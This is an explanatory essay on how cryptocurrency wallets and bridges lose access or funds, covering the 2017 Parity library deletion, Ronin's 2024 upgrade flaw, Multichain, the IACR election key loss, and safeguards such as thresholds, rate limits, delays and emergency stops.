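Parity fixed the set-up function so that it would not run if the records already listed any owners. It published a new library with this check at 16:39 UTC on 20 July, according to the timeline in mattcondon's *Parity Wallet Hack 2* (2017).

The check protected the wallets because each one already had owners, so nobody could set it up a second time. But anyone could also send a request directly to the library, and then, as OpenZeppelin explains, the code ran on the library's own records. Those records listed no owners, because Parity had never run the set-up function on the library itself. The check therefore let the set-up request through, and whoever sent it became the library's owner.

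Claiming ownership of the library would have been harmless if the owner could do nothing with it, since the customers' money was in the wallets. But Parity had built the library from an existing wallet contract, which included a function called kill for retiring an unneeded wallet. Parity explained in a postmortem of 15 November, quoted at length in Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017), that it had changed as little as possible to stay close to the audited original. That was a sensible aim, but the original was a standalone wallet, whose deletion would affect only its owners. Deleting the library affected everyone whose wallet depended on it. Vice reports that the code in use in November had no formal audit, only internal and community review.

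In August a GitHub user called 3esmit told Parity that the library's set-up function was open and recommended running it right after publication, "just to ensure no one will use it". Parity took this for a "convenience enhancement" and left it for a later regular update. The warning, as Vice quotes it, was about unwanted use of the library, not its deletion, which may be why Parity gave it a low priority. Acting on it would have taken one transaction, which anyone could have sent. An outsider could have claimed the library and, as mattcondon suggests, locked it by naming an owner that does not exist.

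### Why the keys no longer worked

At 14:33 UTC on 6 November, a user known as devops199 ran the set-up function on the library and became its only owner. At 15:25, the same user ran kill, which erased the library's code. At 15:54, devops199 reported this on GitHub under the title *anyone can kill your contract*, adding "I accidentally killed it." Parity published a warning about four hours later.

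Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe own a 2-of-3 wallet containing 100 ether, and Ana wants to pay a supplier 10 ether. She signs a request called execute, which names the supplier and the amount, and sends it to the wallet. The wallet has no code of its own for this request, so it forwards the request to the library's fixed address.

| Step | With the library in place | After its deletion |
|---|---|---|
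| Ana requests the payment | The code finds Ana among the owners and records one approval | No code runs |
| Ben confirms it | The code counts two approvals and sends 10 ether | No code runs |
| Chloe confirms it too | Unnecessary | No code runs |
| Ether left in the wallet | 90 | 100 |

Ana doesn't even get an error message. The documentation for Solidity, the language used for most Ethereum contracts, warns that a delegated call to a non-existent account returns "true" (quoted by the code review platform CodeHawks, 2023). Ethereum therefore charges Ana a fee, records her transaction as successful and leaves the money where it was.

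Destefanis and colleagues write that calls to the deleted library return false, but the documentation and devops199's test contradict this. After the deletion, devops199 queried the wallets to check whether various addresses were owners, and the result was always TRUE. According to the code a programmer reproduces in *what happens when contract is making delegatecall to deleted contract*, the wallet's ownership function returned only whether the call to the library had succeeded. Every address therefore appeared to be an owner of every wallet, although no owner could do anything.

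Ana, Ben and Chloe cannot get around this by replacing a keyholder or lowering the threshold, because those requests go to the library too. Their wallet can still receive money, because deposits were the only thing the thin contract handled without the library. Parity said in its security alert, which theserrano (2017) copied in full in *etherium security alert!*, that receiving deposits is the only function the wallet has left. Any ether that somebody pays in by mistake is stuck as well.

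The lockout formula for independent keys does not account for this failure, because it covers only the loss of keys. It also cannot be used to estimate how many wallets will fail together. In July the thief had to attack each wallet separately, and volunteers could use the same flaw to rescue the rest. In November one transaction disabled 587 wallets, and nobody could move the money in them.

### What the owners lost

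Early reports put the loss at $280 million or more. Parity's postmortem lists 513,774.16 ether and some other tokens. That is almost three times as much ether as the thief took from Ronin in 2022. The ether was worth about $156 million at $304 per ether, the price in The Register's *Parity's $280m Ethereum wallet freeze was no accident* (2017). It would be worth about $719 million at $1,400.28, the price that EconoTimes' *Ether’s $1,400 Snapshot Shows a Wide Gap From Its All-Time High* (2026) recorded on 6 December 2026. It was worth $2.5 billion at ether's record price of $4,946.

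More than 300,000 ether, well over half of the total, belonged to the Web3 Foundation, which was behind the planned blockchain Polkadot. CryptoNewz (2017) values Polkadot's share at $98 million and attributes the project to Gavin Wood, who had also founded Parity. Parity's founder therefore had a great deal at stake in the library, so a lack of incentive is unlikely to explain why the warning was neglected.

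The other customers had little prospect of compensation. Parity gave the software away under a licence that disclaims liability, and Proskauer's analysis suggests that a negligence claim would be hard to win in American courts. Even if a customer had won, Parity and its insurers might not have been able to pay.

### Accident or intent?

Two days after the deletion, Parity published an alert describing it as an accident, according to the company's "current understanding". Kosta Popov, the founder of Cappasity, a start-up with 3,264 ether in one of the frozen wallets, argued that devops199's other transactions showed a deliberate attack. The Register found this persuasive and wrote that the user had tried several times to break the system before triggering the flaw.

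The times of the transactions do not support that description. Crowdfund Insider's *Cappasity Says Ethereum Parity Wallet Hack is a Deliberate Act of Fraud* (2017) lists Cappasity's main evidence, two payment requests that devops199 sent to other people's wallets. One went to Polkadot's wallet at 16:01 and the other to Cappasity's a minute later. The library had been deleted at 15:25, and devops199 had already reported the deletion on GitHub, so these requests cannot have been steps towards deleting it.

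After seeing the wallets return TRUE for every address, devops199 may have been testing whether a stranger could now make payments, or may have hoped to take the money. The evidence fits either purpose. devops199 clearly ran both the set-up function and kill deliberately, since neither runs by itself. A thief had nothing to gain from freezing the money, and a vandal had little reason to report the deletion within half an hour. Most likely devops199 meant to delete the contract and did not foresee what would happen to the wallets. Some reports quote a tweet in which devops199 claims to be a beginner, but a reader commented under Naked Security's article that the Twitter account was a parody.

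The distinction made little practical difference to the owners. The security of $156 million should not depend on the competence or good will of whoever finds an unclaimed contract.

### Who should be able to change the code?

Vice reports that Parity admitted it could have prevented the freeze by initialising the library or removing its kill function. Initialising the library would have been the weaker remedy if Parity had kept the owner's key, because a thief or a careless employee with that key could then have deleted the library, as devops199 had. Nobody could have deleted it if it had no kill function or if its owner had been set to an address that nobody controlled.

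Nobody could have repaired it either. If such a library has a flaw, owners can protect their money only by moving it to a new wallet, as Palladino advised on the day of the July theft. This works as long as they can still withdraw and hear about the flaw before a thief uses it.

The alternative is to let somebody replace the code. OpenZeppelin, which had a commercial interest because it was developing a system for this, argued that an upgrade mechanism could have switched the wallets to a safe library. But if the developer controls the upgrades, the developer's key gives access to every wallet. If each key again has an independent 5% chance of theft, a 2-of-3 wallet has a 0.7% chance of being robbed. Adding a single upgrade key with the same 5% risk, held by the developer, raises the wallet's chance to 5.7%, and a thief who gets that key can empty all 587 wallets at once. The thief who robbed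 Humanity Protocol in 2026 used the right to upgrade in much this way.

Destefanis and colleagues would instead let each wallet's owners choose its library. This adds less risk, because any m owners can already pay out the whole balance. But the wallet itself has to contain the code that counts their votes, or deleting the library would disable the vote too. Storing that code in each wallet reduces the savings from sharing a library. Thieves can also trick owners into approving malicious code, as they did at Bybit in 2025.

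Parity's customers got the disadvantages of both approaches, since they could not change the code even if they all agreed, while a stranger could delete it. Several proposals to restore the funds have failed. In the discussion of one, *EIP-999*, an opponent of restoring the library wrote, "Ethereum is as immutable as you design it to be." This is a fair criticism of the people who designed the wallet, but less so of its customers. *EIP-XXXX*, a later appeal on behalf of affected owners, objects that they had no means of preventing the deletion. Strictly speaking, any of them could have prevented it by claiming the library before devops199 did, but very few would have known they could.

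### Ethereum restricts self-destruction

The kill function relied on an instruction called SELFDESTRUCT, which sent a contract's ether to a chosen address and erased its code and records. A change to Ethereum's rules called EIP-6780 restricted the instruction in March 2024. As EIPs Fun's *SELFDESTRUCT only in same transaction* describes, a contract can now erase itself only during the transaction that creates it. In an older contract, the instruction still sends the ether away but leaves the code in place.

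The change was not mainly a response to Parity. Developers were planning a new way of storing Ethereum's data that would make it hard to find everything belonging to a contract that had to be erased, according to the discussion thread *EIP-6780*. They kept the exception because some existing programs create and erase a contract in one step, while all its data is still in a computer's memory. Buterin (2024), in *Next steps in the Purge*, presents the change as an example of making Ethereum simpler and adding new security guarantees. (Vitalik Buterin is one of Ethereum's founders.)

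If someone claimed a similar library today and ran kill, its code would survive and the wallets would keep working. *EIP-XXXX* concludes that this kind of bug cannot recur, which is right for a library that has been on the ledger for months. But it goes too far in stating that SELFDESTRUCT no longer exists, since *EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026) describes cases in which the instruction can still destroy ether. A wallet can also freeze for other reasons, for example if its fixed library address is wrong and contains no code, or if a flaw in the library blocks payments. CodeHawks recommends checking that an address contains code before delegating a call to it. With that check, Ana would have received an error message, but she still could not have withdrawn her money.

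EIP-6780 also changed how some existing contracts behave without changing their code. A contract that nobody can edit still runs under the blockchain's rules, which people can change if enough of the network agrees. The new rule did not help Parity's customers, because it did not restore code that Ethereum had already erased.

### Ronin in 2024: an upgrade set the threshold to zero

Ronin's operators could change their bridge's code, and on 6 August 2024 they accidentally disabled its signature check while upgrading the bridge from version 2 to version 4. Rekt's *Ronin Network* reports that the upgrade required two set-up functions, one for version 3 and one for version 4, and that the team ran only the version 4 function. The version 3 function should have recorded the total voting weight of the bridge's operators, so the total stayed at zero.

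The contract set the minimum weight for a withdrawal as a percentage of that total. Under a 70% rule, for instance, a total of 100 would give a minimum of 70, but a total of zero would give a minimum of zero. Three Sigma's *Introduction to Ronin Network Bridge* explains that any signature was then enough to approve a withdrawal.

The same day, somebody withdrew about 4,000 ether and 2 million USDC, worth roughly $12 million in total. The money went to MEV bots, programs that search the blockchain for profitable transactions. According to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024), white hats made the withdrawals and would receive $500,000 for returning the money. Ronin said in a statement reported by Coinlive that they had taken the maximum the bridge allowed in a single withdrawal. White hats also alerted Ronin, which paused the bridge about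 40 minutes after the first withdrawal, far sooner than in 2022. More than $850 million was still in the bridge.

At both Parity and Ronin, somebody forgot a set-up step, which left a number at zero, and the code allowed requests it should have refused. Anyone could take ownership of Parity's library because it had no owners on record, and anyone could withdraw from Ronin's bridge because it had no voting weight on record. A contract would be safer if it refused every request until somebody had set the number.

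Ronin's flaw existed only because its operators could change the code, but they could also stop the bridge and correct the mistake. Parity had no such option once the library was gone. Ronin's customers were lucky that the people who exploited the flaw were willing to return the money. Ronin's governance process had approved the upgrade without catching the missing step.

A simple test could have exposed either mistake. After publishing new code, a developer can use an outside account to try to take ownership of the contract, or to withdraw money with an invalid signature, and check that the attempt fails.

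## Access lost because keyholders are missing

Quorum is lost when fewer than m keys remain usable by the people entitled to use them. A 5-of-9 arrangement loses quorum when a fifth key goes missing. Its holder may have died, forgotten a passphrase, thrown away an old laptop or gone to prison.

Other failures also block owners' access but need different repairs. At Parity, every owner had a working key, but the program that counted approvals was gone, so spare keys would not have helped. A temporary halt ends when an operator lifts a pause or restarts the validators that went offline. A keyholder who refuses to sign still has a working key and might agree to use it after something such as a court order or a concession.

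These situations can overlap. A pause that nobody lifts is as bad for customers as a lost key. Ahmadvand and colleagues give a bridge's emergency stop at most three points out of five if it has no automatic end and customers have no other way to withdraw their funds. A lost key also gives more power to any holder who refuses to sign. In an 8-of-9 arrangement, no single holder can block a payment while all nine keys work, but once one key is lost, any of the other eight holders can block one.

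### Telling refusal from loss

A keyholder can prove that they still have a key by signing a harmless message, such as today's date, but they can't prove that they have lost it. A holder who wants to block a payment without taking the blame can therefore claim to have lost the key, since the owners see the same missing signature whether the key is lost or withheld.

Owners who face a silent keyholder can find it hard to tell whether that person is unable or unwilling to act. Theft victims have the same difficulty with Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC and can freeze it in anyone's wallet, although no key is missing. According to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, New York prosecutors told Congress that Circle had not honoured court orders to return stolen funds to victims. ICIJ also reports that Circle said it could not comply. The prosecutors alleged a financial motive,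 since Circle earns interest on the dollars behind frozen tokens.

A group can agree in advance to replace any holder who fails to sign a test message within, say, two weeks, so that it doesn't have to judge the holder's motives. This rule would also remove a holder who was ill or travelling. It works only while at least m other holders can still approve the replacement.

### Multichain: one account behind every signature

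Multichain was a bridge that split its signing keys into shares held on several computers. Its user agreement described these as decentralised and "incapable of one-person control", according to the Fantom Foundation, which later sued the company.

On 21 May 2023, Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, known only as Zhaojun, from his home. His colleagues then learned that the operators of the signing computers could no longer log in. All the computers were running in Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team had access to it, according to the company's statement in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). The Block reports that police also took his computers, phones and hardware wallets, along with his backups, which were recovery phrases (lists of words that can regenerate a wallet's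 keys).

At first, customers knew only that some transfers were "stuck". Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* describes how Multichain then said it could not reach its CEO, Zhaojun, and rumours spread that police had arrested the whole team. Multichain did not confirm his arrest until July. Until then, an outsider could not have known whether the signers were unable or unwilling to act, or whether a machine had broken down.

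On 6 July, more than six weeks after the arrest, about $126 million left the bridge. The analysis firm Chainalysis called this an apparent hack or theft by insiders and suggested that somebody might have gained control of the signing keys (International Business Times, *MultiChain Abnormal Transfers Have The Markings Of A Rug Pull, Chainalysis Suggests*). Multichain told customers to stop using the service (The Block, *Multichain issues urgent warning amid $126 million asset outflow*, 2023).

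The cloud account explains why the team lost access, and it is also the most likely route for the theft. Whoever controlled it could use every share, and nobody else could use any share without it. Lowering the signing threshold to one share would therefore not have prevented the lockout, and raising it to every share would not have stopped a thief inside the account.

The effective threshold is based on a list of who can use each key. Judging the risk of a lockout also requires a list of the parties without whom each key is unusable. At Multichain, Zhaojun was on both lists for every key. A second administrator for the cloud account would have made him dispensable, but that person could also have emptied the bridge. Moving the shares to accounts with different owners would have reduced the risk of both theft and lockout.

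The Fantom Foundation won about $2.2 million for its own losses in the Singapore High Court case *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024). Multichain's liquidators were still trying to recover $63 million of stolen USDC in October 2025, according to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025).

### The cryptologists' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body of cryptography experts, lost the result of its 2025 election because one of its three trustees lost a key. The association elects its officers with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts every ballot. Each trustee held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to reveal the result. The association wanted to prevent any two trustees from working together to read individual votes or change the outcome.

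In a notice of 21 November, IACR (2025) told members that one trustee had "irretrievably lost their private key". Decryption needs one factor from each trustee's key, as in the two-share example in the first section. The other two trustees had submitted their factors, but the third cannot be worked out from those. Nobody could count the votes, even though the ballots were intact and the software was working.

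The association pointed members to a public page that listed two shares as submitted and one as missing. The page shows that the count could not go ahead, but it would have looked the same if the trustee had kept the key and declined to use it. There is no sign that this happened, and the association called the loss an "honest but unfortunate human mistake".

The association cancelled the vote and held another from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates. heise online's *WTF* reports that the first vote took a month and was meant to fill seven positions. The association could start again because its members could vote again, but the owners of a locked vault cannot, nor can a group that has encrypted its only copy of a file.

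For the new vote, the association promised that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result and that the trustees would get a written procedure to follow. If each trustee has an independent 5% chance of losing their key, the result can't be decrypted about 14% of the time under the old rule and about 0.7% under the new one. But if each key also has a 5% chance of being stolen, a thief's chance of reading the ballots rises from one in 8,000 to one in 138. Two dishonest trustees can now read them too. This seems a reasonable trade for an association of academics, but it might not be for a national election.

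### How the threshold affects the risk of lockout

Suppose each of nine keyholders has an independent 5% chance of losing their key. Under an 8-of-9 rule, the group can still act if nobody loses a key, which has a 63.0% chance (0.95⁹), or if exactly one person does, which has a 29.9% chance (9 × 0.05 × 0.95⁸). The group is locked out in the remaining 7.1% of cases, compared with about 0.003% under a 5-of-9 rule.

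How long the group has to last matters just as much. The table treats the 5% as a yearly risk, and its middle column assumes the group replaces every lost key at the end of each year if it still has enough keys to do so.

| Arrangement | Lockout within one year | Within ten years, with yearly replacement | Within ten years, without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 27% |
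| 6-of-9 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 52% |
| 7-of-9 | 0.8% | 8% | 77% |
| 8-of-9 | 7% | 52% | 93% |

If each key has a 5% chance of being lost each year, a 5-of-9 group that never replaces lost keys looks very safe in its first year but has more than a one in four chance of locking itself out within ten years. An 8-of-9 group is more likely than not to lock itself out over the same period, even if it replaces lost keys every year. The 5% rate is only an illustration, and careful organisations may do much better.

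Keys can also disappear together. If one organisation keeps four of the nine keys and has a 5% chance of losing all four at once, a 5-of-9 group's yearly risk of lockout rises from 0.003% to 1.1%, because losing any one other key then locks the group out. Under an 8-of-9 rule the risk stays at about 7%, but that organisation can lock everyone out by itself. Ronin's move to eight of nine gave Sky Mavis this power if it still ran four validators.

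### What a backup costs

A keyholder can reduce the risk of losing a key by storing a second copy somewhere else. If each copy has an independent 5% chance of being lost, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. But a thief needs only one copy, so if each also has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the risk of theft rises from 5% to 9.75%.

One backup per key is worthwhile for an 8-of-9 group, because it cuts the risk of lockout from 7% to 0.02% and raises the chance of theft only from one in three billion to one in 15 million. A 5-of-9 group gains little because its risk of lockout was already tiny, and its chance of theft rises from one in 30,000 to about one in 1,300. Backups therefore make most sense for groups with a high threshold, provided each holder keeps the copy away from the original and from everyone else's copies. Humanity Protocol's thief found enough keys for a quorum on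 one developer's machine.

### Replacing keyholders and renewing shares

If each keyholder has a complete key, any m of them can usually approve a new list that replaces a lost key, but they must do this before they lose their quorum. Some groups also let an outsider replace keyholders in an emergency, but that outsider can then replace all of them and take the money. Ahmadvand and colleagues give a bridge their lowest overall score if one party can change its verifiers without a delay. They also mark down unexplained changes of signers in the previous 90 days, since an observer can't easily tell a routine replacement from the start of a theft.

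A delay makes an emergency route safer because it gives the regular keyholders time to object. The delay has to work as intended, though, and Liquid's did not in 2020, when its emergency keys became usable too early.

If the holders have shares of a single key, they can rebuild a lost share without assembling the key. In the example from the first section, the secret was 7, the line was y = 7 + 3x, and any two of five people could recover the secret. Suppose the third person has lost their share, 16. The first two people have 10 and 13, and because the points lie on a line, the missing share is 2 × 13 − 10. To avoid revealing their own shares, they agree on a random number, say 50. The first sends the third person 50 − 10 = 40, and the second sends 26 − 50 = −24. The third person adds these to get 16. With the remainder arithmetic that real schemes use, the third person learns nothing else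 from the two messages.

The lost share may still be in a drawer, or a thief may have it. To make it useless, the group renews all the shares by adding a random line that passes through zero at x = 0, such as y = 2x. The shares 10, 13, 16, 19 and 22 become 12, 17, 22, 27 and 32. These lie on y = 7 + 5x, so the secret is still 7. Anyone who combines the first person's old share with the second person's new one gets a line that gives 3 at x = 0, which is the wrong secret. In practice, each holder contributes a random line and the group adds them, so nobody knows the combined line.

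Renewal protects against theft, but a careless renewal can lock the group out. A holder who is offline that day keeps an old share that can't be combined with the new ones, and backups of old shares become useless too. If five holders in a 6-of-9 group miss the renewal and the other four erase their old shares, only five old shares and four new ones remain, so nobody can recover the key. The group should check that at least m holders can use their new shares before anyone erases an old one. A thief can still use the old shares until the holders erase them.

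### Drills

Yearly replacement works only if the group knows which keys are missing, and a holder may not discover a loss until someone asks them to sign. A regular drill in which every holder signs a test message reveals the loss sooner. Ahmadvand and colleagues apply similar reasoning when they score emergency stops out of five. A manual stop that nobody has tested gets at most four points, and one that needs every keyholder's approval gets three, the same as a stop controlled by a single account.

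In the cryptologists' election, a test before voting opened would have revealed a key that was already missing, and the association could have set up a new one with little effort. A test during the vote could not have saved the ballots already cast, which were encrypted with the old key, but it could have let the association end the vote sooner.

An ordinary drill would probably not have exposed Multichain's weakness, because the operators could presumably log in and sign until the arrest. Multichain would have needed a drill in which the others tried to sign without Zhaojun's account. Companies may be reluctant to lock out their chief executive, but only this kind of drill tests whether a group can manage without one of its members.

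Drills also carry some risk, because they bring keys out of storage and get people used to signing on request. A thief can exploit that habit by sending a real payment order labelled as a test. The holders need a way to read what they are signing, which Bybit's signers lacked.

### Lost bitcoin that moved again

Outsiders who describe keys as permanently lost usually have no evidence except that the coins haven't moved. In 2018 a developer known as quickben22 listed 92,076 "lost" Bitcoin addresses that had sent nothing for at least six years. By November 2026, about 245,000 bitcoin, worth $14.7 billion, had left 9,990 of them, according to CoinLab's *About 245,000 BTC Left 'Lost' Wallets Tracked Since 2018* (2026). Almost a third of that came from eight addresses, which sent out 80,009 bitcoin within 11 hours on 4 July 2025 after 14 years of inactivity.

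Many of these owners had probably never lost their keys and had no reason to sell. The figures are therefore a reason not to assume that inactive wallets are lost, but they are little help in estimating how often people recover keys they know they have lost. They also don't show that the original owners moved the money. As quickben22 points out in Basis Desk's *Dormant Bitcoin Wallets Move $14.7B Since 2018* (2026), a transaction shows only that somebody has the key, and that could be an heir or a thief.

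The other 82,086 addresses still hold about 2.26 million bitcoin. Fortune (2024) cited Chainalysis data suggesting that the total of truly lost bitcoin might settle at around 1.5 million. If both figures are right, somebody still has the keys to at least a third of the bitcoin in those dormant addresses. This matters in a New York lawsuit where a plaintiff called "Noah Doe" claims 39,069 dormant addresses as abandoned property. Basis Desk reports that several of them have since become active, and that one holder has asked the court to dismiss the case.

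Access is occasionally regained even when keys really were missing. An Irish drug dealer had written down the keys to 6,000 bitcoin, but the keys disappeared around the time of his arrest in 2017. The authorities seized the bitcoin two years later but could not move it. AMBCrypto reports that Irish police have now gained access to 500 of them with Europol's help, though it doesn't explain how.

Random guessing is not a practical way to recover a lost key, since Basis Desk puts the odds of hitting one of the listed addresses at one in 10⁴³. A mathematical breakthrough could change that, as could a quantum computer, which Ahmadvand and colleagues note would break discrete logarithms, the kind of problem that protects Bitcoin's keys. Owners could then recover lost keys, but thieves could compute them too.

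A group that is one key short of its quorum, such as a 5-of-9 group with four working keys, can regain control by finding any one of its missing keys. But a stranger who finds all five missing keys can take everything the group holds, so a group that still has its quorum should cancel a missing key even if it is almost certain that the key is in a landfill.

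## Limiting a loss beforehand and undoing it afterwards

Thieves who have m keys, or who find a flaw that lets them bypass the keys, can withdraw any amount from a contract unless another rule restricts them. Operators commonly add three such rules: a rate limit caps how much can be paid out per period, a delay postpones payments and changes of settings, and an emergency stop halts all payments. If these rules fail or are missing, the owners need someone to recover the money, replace it or rewrite the ledger.

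### How much a thief can take before the stop

Suppose every payment draws on a single allowance. It starts at C₀ and refills at rate r, and somebody stops the bridge after a time Δ. If the vault holds V, then

$$\text{loss} \leq \min\{\,V,\; C_0 + r\Delta\,\}$$

A thief can take the whole initial allowance at once and then the refill as it arrives, but never more than the vault contains. If the allowance is $1 million and refills at $1 million a day, about $41,667 becomes available each hour. The loss is then at most about $1.04 million if the operator stops the bridge after one hour, and at most $2 million after a full day. The initial allowance accounts for nearly all of the loss if the operator reacts quickly, and the refill rate matters more the longer the theft goes unnoticed.

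The formula assumes that the allowance refills gradually. If the whole $1 million is restored at midnight instead, a thief who starts at 23:45 can take one allowance immediately and another 15 minutes later, so the loss can reach $2 million even if stopping the theft takes only an hour. Ronin's limit of $50 million a day, introduced after the 2022 theft, reset at midnight.

Ahmadvand and colleagues, who derive the formula, add that the bound is V if the attacker can lift the limit. The bound also fails if money can leave the vault without drawing on the allowance. In nine of the 36 code failures they replayed, the attacker spent money from customers' own wallets, using permissions the customers had given the bridge's contracts. A limit only on withdrawals from the vault would not have applied to any of the nine.

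A strict limit is hard on honest customers. Bridges together carry more than $24 billion a month, so one with a tenth of that traffic moves about $80 million a day and could not operate on a refill of $1 million. Ahmadvand and colleagues' rating scheme gives its top mark for rate limits to a bridge that can lose at most 5% of its backing in 24 hours. For a vault of $540 million, the amount stolen from Ronin, that is $27 million. Even under this limit, if all customers wanted to leave at once, they would need about 20 days to get out, and those at the back of the queue might reasonably panic. Somebody could also block everyone else by deliberately sending money back and forth until the allowance ran out, paying only the fees.

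### Time to object

Thieves often change a bridge's settings before they rob it, for example by installing new code or naming themselves as its owner. A delay on such changes gives defenders time to notice and cancel them. Without one, the warning is very short. Ahmadvand and colleagues could time the gap between the change and the theft in seven hacks, and in four of them it was under an hour. At DIMO, a network for car data, the thief withdrew the money 24 seconds after installing malicious code, too soon for any human to have read an alert and responded.

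With a 48-hour delay, the malicious code at DIMO would have been publicly visible for that long before it could run. In six of the replays described below, the delay and a stop together cancel the attacker's change before it takes effect.

Delays don't help if nobody is watching. At Yala, which issued a dollar-pegged token, an attacker used a leftover key to connect the bridge to a counterfeit partner contract, then waited 32 days before using the connection. Two days' notice would have helped little, because the team missed the connection for a month. At EvoDeFi, the operator gave three accounts the power to withdraw customers' deposits more than five months before the money left, and the people who could have cancelled that change were the ones who had made it.

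A delay also slows repairs. An operator who finds a flaw in the bridge's code has to wait 48 hours to install the correction, and thieves may find the flaw by reading the correction in the meantime. The operator therefore needs a way to stop the bridge immediately while the correction is pending.

### Who may stop the bridge

Stopping a bridge has to be quick, which argues for letting a few people do it, but whoever can stop it can also freeze every customer's money. Suppose nine people share this power, and each has a 30% chance of answering an alarm within an hour and a 5% chance of losing control of their key to an attacker.

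| Keyholders needed to stop the bridge | Chance of a stop within an hour | Chance that an attacker can freeze everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 96% | 37% |
| 2 of 9 | 80% | 7% |
| 5 of 9 | 10% | 0.003% |

A stop that needs the same five keys as a payment will usually come too late. Requiring only one or two keys is much more effective, and an unnecessary stop does less damage than a theft as long as somebody can end it. Ahmadvand and colleagues advise operators to keep the keys that stop the bridge separate from the keys that move assets. Otherwise a thief who has captured enough keys to move assets may also be able to restart the bridge.

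An automatic end keeps a stop from becoming an indefinite freeze, but the stop may end before the bridge is safe to reopen. Sky Mavis needed three months to reopen Ronin safely, and a stop that expired after a week would have exposed whatever was left in the vault. A bridge could let two keyholders stop it for a few days and require a majority to extend the stop. The majority could still freeze the money permanently, but a majority can usually do that anyway by refusing to sign.

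Customers can be locked out of their funds even if nobody misuses a stop. In August 2023, shortly after its launch, the Shibarium blockchain stalled under heavy traffic. Withdrawals depended on the blockchain, so deposits stayed locked until it recovered.

### Replaying past hacks with the safeguards in place

To estimate how much these safeguards help, Ahmadvand and colleagues replayed the 65 hacks in their catalogue that cost money. They described each bridge by its keys, thresholds, withdrawal routes and reserves, and each attack by what the attacker controlled. A program called PRISM worked through every state the attack could reach with different safeguards switched on. The attacker in the model asks for the full allowance at the start, for the refill just before the stop, and again afterwards.

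The "limit and stop" in the table are those from the worked example: a $1 million allowance that refills at $1 million a day, and a stop after one hour. The full set of safeguards adds preventive measures, such as independent signers and checks on where a signer's information comes from, but only for the 29 set-up failures. For the 36 hacks that exploited faulty code, the full set includes only the limit, the stop and the delay.

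| Safeguards in the model | Total loss |
|---|---|
| None | $3,522 million |
| Limit and stop | $123 million |
| Limit, stop and a 48-hour delay on changes | $120 million |
| Full set | $33 million |
| Full set, but the stop takes a day | about $60 million |
| Full set, but the stop takes a day and the allowance is $5 million | about $195 million |

The fall from $3.52 billion to $33 million, a factor of about 105, is the figure Ahmadvand and colleagues put in their summary. Much of it follows from how they set up the model. Under the full set, 28 of the 29 set-up failures cost nothing, because the model gives each bridge an additional key that the attacker has not captured and cannot capture. The hard part in practice is finding such a keyholder, as AFX Trade and Shibarium showed. (The one remaining failure is Celer, where a hijacked website sent customers' payments straight to the attacker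 and no money passed through the bridge's contracts.)

The remaining $33 million is a little less than 36 times the $1.04 million bound, because some hacks took less than that. So it mostly reflects the allowance the researchers chose, and a different allowance would change it greatly, as the last row shows.

The $120 million figure is more informative because it doesn't assume that anyone chose good keyholders or wrote correct code. But 65 thefts of $1.04 million each would total only about $68 million. The remaining $52 million or more must have left by routes that the shared allowance did not cover, presumably ones outside the bridges' contracts, which the model does not limit. Losses through a few uncovered routes can therefore be almost as large as losses through all the covered ones.

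The $3 million saving in the model understates the delay's value, because the limit has already capped most losses before the delay takes effect, and the model leaves out the possibility that the attacker removes the limit. Without the delay, a thief with the right key to a real bridge could raise the limit first and then rob the vault.

Ronin's operators managed a stop within an hour in 2024 after a warning from white hats, but in 2022 Harmony had needed more than 14 hours and Sky Mavis six days. The one-day rows are therefore a better guide to an ordinary operator. In those rows, the loss still falls by a factor of 59 with the $1 million allowance and 18 with the $5 million one.

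Two reviewers who read only the published accounts of the thefts agreed with the model's outcome in 20 of the 22 cases they checked, so the encoding is probably sound. No replay can show how thieves would have adapted. With only $1 million available at a time, some would have looked for a route the limit didn't cover, and others might not have attempted the theft.

### The DAO: Ethereum takes the money back

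Ethereum has rewritten its ledger once to undo a theft. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, and in the spring of 2016 it collected about 14% of all the ether in existence. When members withdrew their share, the contract sent the ether before reducing their balance. On 17 June 2016 a thief exploited this with a program that started another withdrawal each time it received ether, before the contract had updated the balance. The thief took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

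The DAO's own rules then delayed the thief, since nobody could withdraw the ether from the offshoot of the fund it had moved into for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to prepare a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that all participants must adopt if they want to stay on the same ledger. This one made an exception to the normal rules by moving the ether in the DAO and its offshoots to a new contract at a chosen block. The contract could only refund investors, at one ether per 100 DAO tokens.

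Before the fork, an informal poll of ether holders weighted votes by how much ether each voter had. About 87% of the weighted vote was in favour, though the voters held only around 5% of the supply. The fork took effect on 20 July 2016. Some participants refused to install the new software and kept using the old ledger, on which the thief still owned the money. That ledger survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

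The developers could write the exception, but they could not force anyone to run it. The refund worked because most of the people who ran Ethereum's software, and most of the exchanges and businesses that dealt in ether, accepted the new ledger as the real one.

### EIP-999: Ethereum leaves Parity's funds frozen

Owners of the frozen Parity wallets hoped for similar help. In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, who worked for Parity, published a formal proposal, *EIP-999*, to restore the library that devops199 had deleted. At a chosen block, every computer on the network would put a corrected version of the code at the library's old address, and nobody could claim or delete it. The wallets still stored their lists of owners and thresholds, so they would work again as before.

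Restoring the library was a milder request than the DAO fork in one respect, because it would have moved no money. The 2016 fork took ether from an account that held it under the contract's literal rules and gave it to others. Restoring the library would not have required anyone to judge who the rightful owners were. The only people who might have lost anything were other holders of ether, whose coins would have been slightly less scarce with half a million more in circulation. An early commenter on the proposal's discussion page called it "the least evil" of the suggested rescues.

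Most of the replies were hostile, and their main objection was that repairing this mistake would require a reason for not repairing others. Several people pointed out that many owners had lost ether through their own or somebody else's errors, had waited longer, and had no company to speak for them. One asked whether they would be entitled to a recovery if they named the wrong owner for their wallet and lost everything.

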